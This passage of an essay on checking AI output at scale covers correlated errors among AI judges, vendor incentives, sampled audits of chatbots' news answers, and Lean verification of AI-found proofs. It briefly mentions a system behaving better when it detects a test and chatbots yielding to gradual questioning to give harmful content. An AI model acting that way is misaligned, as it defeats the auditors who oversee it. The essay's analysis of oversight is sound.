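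AI checkers have since become routine. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) write in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that models now grade tests, filter training data, supply the rewards that other models learn from, and monitor systems in use. The AI scan of curl's code grew out of the same idea. But code is easier to check than most of what chatbots tell readers, and the people who worked with CriticGPT were paid to check it.

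A checking model may also make the same mistake as the model it checks. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to thousands of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

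Adding more models doesn't remove the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the others sometimes outvoted it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) calculates that a panel of nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong at once on 5.1% of the items.

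### Two checkers that each miss 10%

Suppose two models check 1,000 false sentences, and each misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Gorbett and colleagues give the general formula, in which *p* and *q* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the models' errors:

share that both miss = p × q + r × √(p(1 − p)) × √(q(1 − q))

With both rates at 10%, this simplifies to 1% + 9% × r.

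| Correlation between errors | Share that both miss | False sentences missed, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.3% | 33 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 (identical errors) | 10% | 100 |

Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.25 between the answers of 15 openly available models that judged simple claims. At that level, the extra checker is still worth having because it cuts the misses from 100 to 33, but that is more than three times as many as there would be if the models' errors were independent. They add that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written. The extra checker can also increase false warnings. If each model wrongly flags 5% of sound sentences, and the product shows a warning whenever either does, up to 10% of sound sentences will carry one.

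Choosing a checker from another company helps only slightly. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with several methods, including one that reads a model's internal activity instead of its answers. With that method, the correlation was 0.36 between models of the same family and 0.26 between models of different families, and the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. The gain is small because, under the formula, joint misses also depend on each model's own miss rate. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.25 to 0.15 would reduce joint misses from 3.3% to 2.4%, while halving each model's own miss rate to 5% would reduce them to 1.4% with the correlation still at 0.25.

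Some errors that two models share can be detected without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model to judge a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But two models that had learned the wrong cost of the bridge from the town's page would both consistently say that it cost less than $50 million and deny that it cost more, so they would pass the test and agree with each other.

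### Should a vendor mark its own product?

The company that makes a chatbot is in the best position to check its answers. Webb had to disguise his automated browser to collect Google's answers, and he couldn't know exactly which text Gemini had received before it wrote them. Google has both the answers and that text, and it could check every answer instead of a few thousand.

The vendor also has reasons to check its own answers leniently. Customers see each orange highlight as a sign that the product may be wrong, so a rival that shows no highlights looks more reliable. The vendor decides how much evidence a green mark requires, and a lenient standard pleases more users than a strict one. These incentives don't show that Google changed its double-check page for commercial reasons, since too many false alarms or too few people pressing the button would explain the change equally well.

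Even an honest vendor would show too many green marks if it used its own model as the checker. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and that models from the judge's own company tended to benefit most.

Outside measurement is the obvious safeguard, though outsiders, including Oumi, have interests too. Google has disputed the findings of both Pew and Oumi, and some of its objections are fair. It has also published an unflattering test of its own, in which Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time without search. But outsiders can't put a mark beside a sentence while someone is reading it. The woman who asked about the bridge could paste the answer into a chatbot from another company, which has no stake in protecting the first one. But if both chatbots rely on the town's page, both will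 give her the $40 million figure.

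## Which ways of checking AI output could scale?

Volunteers can't read billions of AI answers, and AI checkers make some of the same mistakes they look for. Earlier projects were also held back by too few readers, abuse that nobody had time to moderate, organised voting and a lack of money, and a better design would have to cope with these too. Four designs look plausible: AI-written notes across the whole Web, audits of random samples, proofs that a computer can check, and paid experts in a narrow field.

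### Notes for the whole Web

The closest thing to a new Third Voice is "Community notes for everything", an idea in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). Forethought is a research organisation that studies how society might handle advanced AI. Under its proposal, a small card would appear beside a questionable claim on any website, with context that a large consensus of readers would find helpful. AI would do most of the work:

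1. A model reads the text and decides whether it needs a note.
2. If it does, the model drafts a short note and links it to a longer report with sources.
3. A classifier, here a program trained to predict readers' reactions, estimates whether a broad consensus would find the note helpful. Its estimate depends on where the text appears, because a hobby forum and a newspaper have different readers.
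4. If the estimate is high enough, the reader's browser shows the note at once. Readers' actual reactions then serve as a check on the classifier.

Forethought guesses that checking a tweet would take about 1,000 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge, and would cost 1 to 10 cents with a good model. The largest feed of posts that X offers to AI note writers has about 24,400 posts a day, so covering it would cost $244 to $2,440 a day, which is trivial for a large company. Checking ChatGPT's estimated 4.3 billion daily answers would cost $43 million to $430 million a day, even if they were no longer than tweets, and each check would serve only one reader. Prices have probably fallen since December 2025, but even after a tenfold fall, the cost would be at least $4 million a day. The design therefore suits published text much better than private answers.

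| Old obstacle | What AI changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Too few readers | The first user already sees notes | People must install the software, or a platform must build it in |
| Moderation | Strangers can't post insults or spam | The operator answers for every unfair note |
| Organised voting | Notes can appear before anyone votes | Groups can rate notes down and so mislead the classifier |
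| Money | A note costs cents | Text with few readers is still too expensive |
| Human attention | Predictions replace many ratings | People must still rate enough notes to keep the predictions accurate |

The classifier would also share the main weakness of X's Community Writer, because it would learn to predict agreement instead of accuracy.

### Who would run it?

An independent operator could offer a browser extension, but it would face the same privacy doubts as Third Voice and the same risk of removal from browser stores as Dissenter. Extensions also don't work inside most phone apps. Page owners would object too, as Ella Dawson did when critics annotated her blog on Genius. Those critics had to write their notes by hand, whereas software could annotate every personal blog for a few cents a post.

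Forethought expects that most people won't seek out such a tool, and suggests building it into platforms they already use. This would reach more readers but give the platform control. X and Meta run the notes they show and can change the rules. They have much less reason to let an outsider mark posts on their platforms as misleading, and even less to let one mark advertisements. Forethought names adoption as a main challenge, but its suggestions deal more with how to reach users than with why a platform would agree.

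Forethought also suggests letting other systems use the notes. It compares them to weather satellite data, which almost nobody looks at directly but which improves everybody's forecasts. Chatbots, for example, could look up notes before answering, and platforms would only have to make their posts readable.

Whoever runs the system could also become hard to replace. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* calls this "trust lock-in". People adopt a tool because others trust it, and the tool may then recommend itself over its rivals, whether or not it deserves that trust. Forethought considers this the central danger for misinformation tracking and recommends letting outsiders inspect how such tools work. X already allows much of this inspection for Community Notes.

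### Rating the source

Forethought's companion idea, reliability tracking, would attach a score to the person or organisation that makes a claim. Software would collect a politician's past statements and check a sample of them, comparing factual claims with primary sources, predictions with later events, and promises with what the politician did. A browser widget would show the results, with a warning for unreliable sources. Forethought estimates that assessing one person's record would cost between a few cents and a few hundred dollars, and every reader could use the same assessment.

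Like Web of Trust's site-wide marks, such a score can't show whether a particular claim is right. Someone could also earn a high score with true but trivial statements, then use it to get an important lie believed. Forethought anticipates that people might say only boring things or delete old statements that proved wrong, and proposes tracking both.

People with bad scores might sue. Forethought thinks it would help to use a transparent method and make clear that the scores only report that method's results. PubPeer's experience suggests that these steps might help win a lawsuit but wouldn't prevent one.

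A chatbot can also have a track record, and it is easier to assess than a politician because its answers to users provide a huge number of statements to sample.

### Checking a random sample

In a sampled audit, an auditor draws answers at random, checks them, and uses the share of errors to estimate the error rate of the whole system. Suppose the true rate is about 5%, and the auditor wants to know it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The standard formula is:

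sample size = 1.96² × error rate × (1 − error rate) / margin²

= 3.8416 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01² ≈ 1,825

The formula uses 1.96 because 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its middle. It doesn't include the number of answers the system produces, because a randomly chosen answer has a 5% chance of being wrong whether there are a million others or four billion. If each check takes ten minutes, which is a guess, eight people could finish the checks in a week. Rating notes on ChatGPT's errors would take an estimated 1.1 million hours a day.

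Showing that serious failures are very rare takes more work. If one answer in 10,000 fails, the chance that *n* random answers contain no failure is 0.9999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 29,956. So an auditor needs about 30,000 checks without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. At ten minutes each, that is two and a half years of work for one person. If one check finds a failure, the auditor needs about 47,000 checks in total.

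The checkers also have to be very accurate. If they wrongly fail 1% of sound answers, 30,000 checks will produce about 300 false failures, and someone will have to recheck each one. If they miss half of the real failures, the auditor needs twice as many checks.

### The broadcasters' audit

In October 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a large audit of this kind, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In late May and early June, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They rated accuracy, sourcing, context, whether the answer separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions that the source didn't contain.

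They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and 81% had some issue. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. Gemini did worst, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, compared with 30 to 37% for the others.

Gemini's headline figure, the worst of the four assistants, came almost entirely from sourcing problems. In the EBU's detailed results, 14% of Gemini's answers had significant factual inaccuracies, compared with 16% of Perplexity's, 18% of Copilot's and 20% of ChatGPT's. Gemini's lead over Perplexity is small enough to be chance.

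The 45% is less certain than the margin of about 1.9 points that would apply to a random sample of answers to news questions, because the broadcasters chose the questions. They picked 30 from audiences' popular searches, partly because most of the broadcasters had published something on those subjects. The rate of significant issues other than sourcing varied from 9% for a question about the 2026 World Cup to 48% for one about whether Trump was starting a trade war, so a different set of 30 questions could easily have moved the total by several points. The broadcasters also asked the assistants to use their reporting where possible, and lifted the technical blocks that normally keep AI companies out. The 45% is good evidence that these assistants handled news badly in mid-2025, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT is wrong in general.

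Quality control consisted mostly of the broadcasters' project teams rechecking every significant issue that a journalist had reported. This would have removed false alarms but would not have found errors the journalists had missed.

### Repeating the audit

An audit is most useful when someone repeats it. The BBC had run a smaller study a few months earlier, and the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's results fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. Some of the improvement may be due to easier questions. The broadcasters had to choose the second set further in advance, so it contained fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants.

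EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but said the amount of human work involved made it hard to keep up. In July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), it was still quoting the 45% figure, which was based on versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that were more than a year old. By then, 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey were using chatbots for news. Software could do most of the checking if people checked enough of the same answers to correct for its mistakes, as Agnoli and colleagues did with Google's health summaries.

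Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, has since started a smaller audit that it plans to repeat. According to *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, collecting about 1,540 answers from each, and scored the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the main false claims behind the sensitive political questions. But some gave outdated figures as current, or described a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are far too few to estimate a general error rate, but asking them daily can reveal answers that change from one day to the next, which the broadcasters' single round could not.

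Full Fact argues that auditors should be independent of the AI companies, and reports that the head of Microsoft AI has said the same. But only the company has a record of what its users ask, so outside auditors have to make up questions. The best arrangement would be for an outside auditor to draw real conversations at random from the company's records. This raises a privacy problem, because removing names does little to protect people's privacy, as Web of Trust's users discovered.

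### What would a sample miss?

A sample of 1,825 answers measures common errors well and rare ones hardly at all. The table assumes 4.3 billion answers a day.

| True failure rate | Failures a day | Chance that 1,825 checks find any |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3 million | 84% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 430,000 | 17% |
| 1 in 1 million | 4,300 | 0.2% |

Errors that affect one group are also easy to miss. If a chatbot gets half of its answers wrong in a language that 0.1% of its users speak, this adds only 0.05 percentage points to its overall error rate. An auditor can sample that language separately, but only if they think to check it.

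Other errors appear only in long conversations. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes chatbots that got facts right but gave way under gradual or sympathetic questioning. In one pattern, a model refused harmful content at first but allowed it later. The broadcasters could not have seen this because they asked each question in a new conversation.

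A system could also hide its errors from auditors by behaving better whenever it detected a test. The broadcasters' questions would have been easy to detect because the standard wording began by asking for a particular broadcaster's sources. Auditors can avoid this problem by sampling real conversations after they have finished, since the system can't predict which ones they will pick.

Even a perfect audit does not correct any answers by itself. The woman who asked about the bridge still believes that it cost $40 million. The audit helps her only if its results lead the company to improve its chatbot or lead her to choose a better one.

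### Letting a computer check every step

Some AI output doesn't need sampling, because a program can check all of it. The clearest example is mathematics written in Lean, a programming language for stating and proving theorems. A small program called the kernel checks that every step of a proof follows from axioms or earlier results by fixed rules, and rejects the proof if any step fails. Mathematicians add their results to a shared library, Mathlib, and the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) points out that later researchers can build on them.

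On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI. It is about 17 million lines long, so one person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 years of full-time work to finish it.

The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks, taken from a guide that a blog had published a week earlier, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026):

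1. The formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people reported that it did.
3. The code proves exactly that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools confirmed this.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

The last check used several programs because any one of them can have a bug. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, shows a very short bogus proof that Lean accepted because of a bug in all stable versions up to 4.33.1. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Sutherland reports compiling Alpöge's proof with version 4.33.1. But one separately written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes, and two others come with mathematical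 proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, so Lean's bug can't explain the result.

This design avoids most of the old problems. It needs no audience, nobody can vote a proof down, and there are no moderators for a hostile group to wear out. The kernel checks every step, so rare or deliberately hidden errors are no harder to catch than ordinary ones. Checking does take computing power. Xena describes a check of an earlier 13-million-line proof that ran out of memory and needed a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. To guard against malicious code in the files, the communities ran their checks on an exported copy that couldn't execute anything.

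### What people still had to read

The first of the four checks needs human judgement, because no program can know what a mathematician had in mind. Xena gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean version makes the same claim about all "natural numbers". It looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

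For the Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation, people had about twenty lines to read. Artificial Wasteland's web page *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause and explains that the main statement was already in Mathlib. That statement is that every point where a function called zeta equals zero, apart from the negative even numbers, lies on a certain line. It also excludes the point 1, where zeta has no value. Lean requires a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns about −0.977 there.

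*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes how David Loeffler and Michael Stoll built this part of the library. Loeffler's first announced version of the Riemann hypothesis didn't exclude the point 1, and two other mathematicians noticed. If the arbitrary value Mathlib assigns to zeta at 1 had happened to be 0, the statement would have been false for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis. The value wasn't 0, so the slip was harmless, but it took experts to see the risk.

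Other statements are much longer. Xena reports that a machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, a theorem in algebra, depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the most unusual groups. In about 38 of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader could assume that any Lean code checks the whole paper.

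AI can translate ordinary mathematics into Lean, but it sometimes changes the meaning. In a pilot study, *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) found such changes in 19% of a leading AI translator's statements about graduate-level analysis. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a tool that translates students' proofs so that Lean can check them. Experts judged that it had mistranslated 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones, so it was less reliable on the steps that most need checking. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the tool silently corrected it because Lean wouldn't accept the step as written.

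Software can expose some bad translations into Lean. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) flags a problem when Lean proves two different answers to it, which should be impossible. The check flagged 1.8% of the statements written by the model GPT-5.6 Sol, but it can't catch a wrong statement that has only one answer. People miss some too. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) reports at least three translations that a majority of human reviewers accepted but Lean showed to be unfaithful.

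Lean also checks only the Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, with its Lean version and finds that the two arguments don't match. The Lean proof can still be correct, but it doesn't show that the written one is. Readers may also have to wait for an explanation. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide that still takes thirteen steps for granted.

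Programs can have machine-checked proofs as well. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes an AI that rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. The theorem covers only files under a gigabyte. It also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller, so a program that copied its input would satisfy it. Someone has to notice such gaps in a specification. In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), AI writes the specifications too. On three real projects, it produced over 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. This is a good way to find bugs, but people would need to read all the theorem statements to know what the proofs guarantee.

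A program can check that the auditor's figures add up to $52 million, but not that the town paid the invoices or that the auditor included them all, so none of these checks can establish what the bridge cost.

### Paying people who know the subject

Some errors need a person who knows the material to catch them. In the broadcasters' study, Gemini answered a question about whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute by quoting a satirical Radio France programme as if it were news. It altered the quote and linked to a video that contained none of the information. Radio France's reviewer knew the programme was a comedy. Software that compared the answer with a transcript would have caught the altered words, but it could easily have missed that the source was satire.

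Experts can't check every AI answer, but in a narrow field they may not have to. Suppose the town runs a chatbot that gets 1,000 questions a week, most of them versions of the same 50. The town could pay an accountant to approve 50 answers, including the one on the cost of the bridge, and have the chatbot use them word for word. At half an hour each, that would take 25 hours, no matter how many residents ask. Unusual questions would still get unchecked answers.

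Paying people, or making the work part of their jobs, gets dull checking done. The broadcasters' 271 journalists rated 98% of the answers the study could have produced, an average of about 11 per journalist, while many Community Notes never get enough ratings. But paid checkers aren't always thorough or available, as OpenAI's CriticGPT test and SpinSpotter's hired students showed. Funders can also stop paying, as Meta did with its American fact-checkers.

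Liability gives named experts a reason to be careful, because a mistake could lose them a job or a lawsuit, but it also gives them a reason to charge more and avoid the hardest questions. The legal cases in science, such as the complaint against Elisabeth Bik, mostly involve people who criticised others. An employer could at least pay for an expert's defence.

Bounties pay only for errors that somebody finds, but a person still has to judge every report:

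cost per confirmed error = bounty + cost of judging one report / share of reports that are right

If a chatbot company pays $50 for each confirmed error and spends $15 judging each report, each confirmed error costs it $80 in total when half the reports are right. When only one in 25 is right, roughly what curl faced at its worst, the total is $425, of which $375 is for judging. Bounties therefore work best where reports come with evidence quick to test, such as code that reproduces a bug or a counterexample that Lean accepts.

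Bounty hunters choose where to look, so they can find rare or targeted errors that a random sample would almost certainly miss. A speaker of a small language, for example, would soon notice if a chatbot got half its answers in that language wrong. But if the hunters find nothing, the error rate is still unknown, because nobody knows how hard they looked. Some might also create the errors they report, by publishing a false page and waiting for a chatbot to repeat it. Anyone who makes more from an error than the bounty pays has a reason to keep quiet about it.
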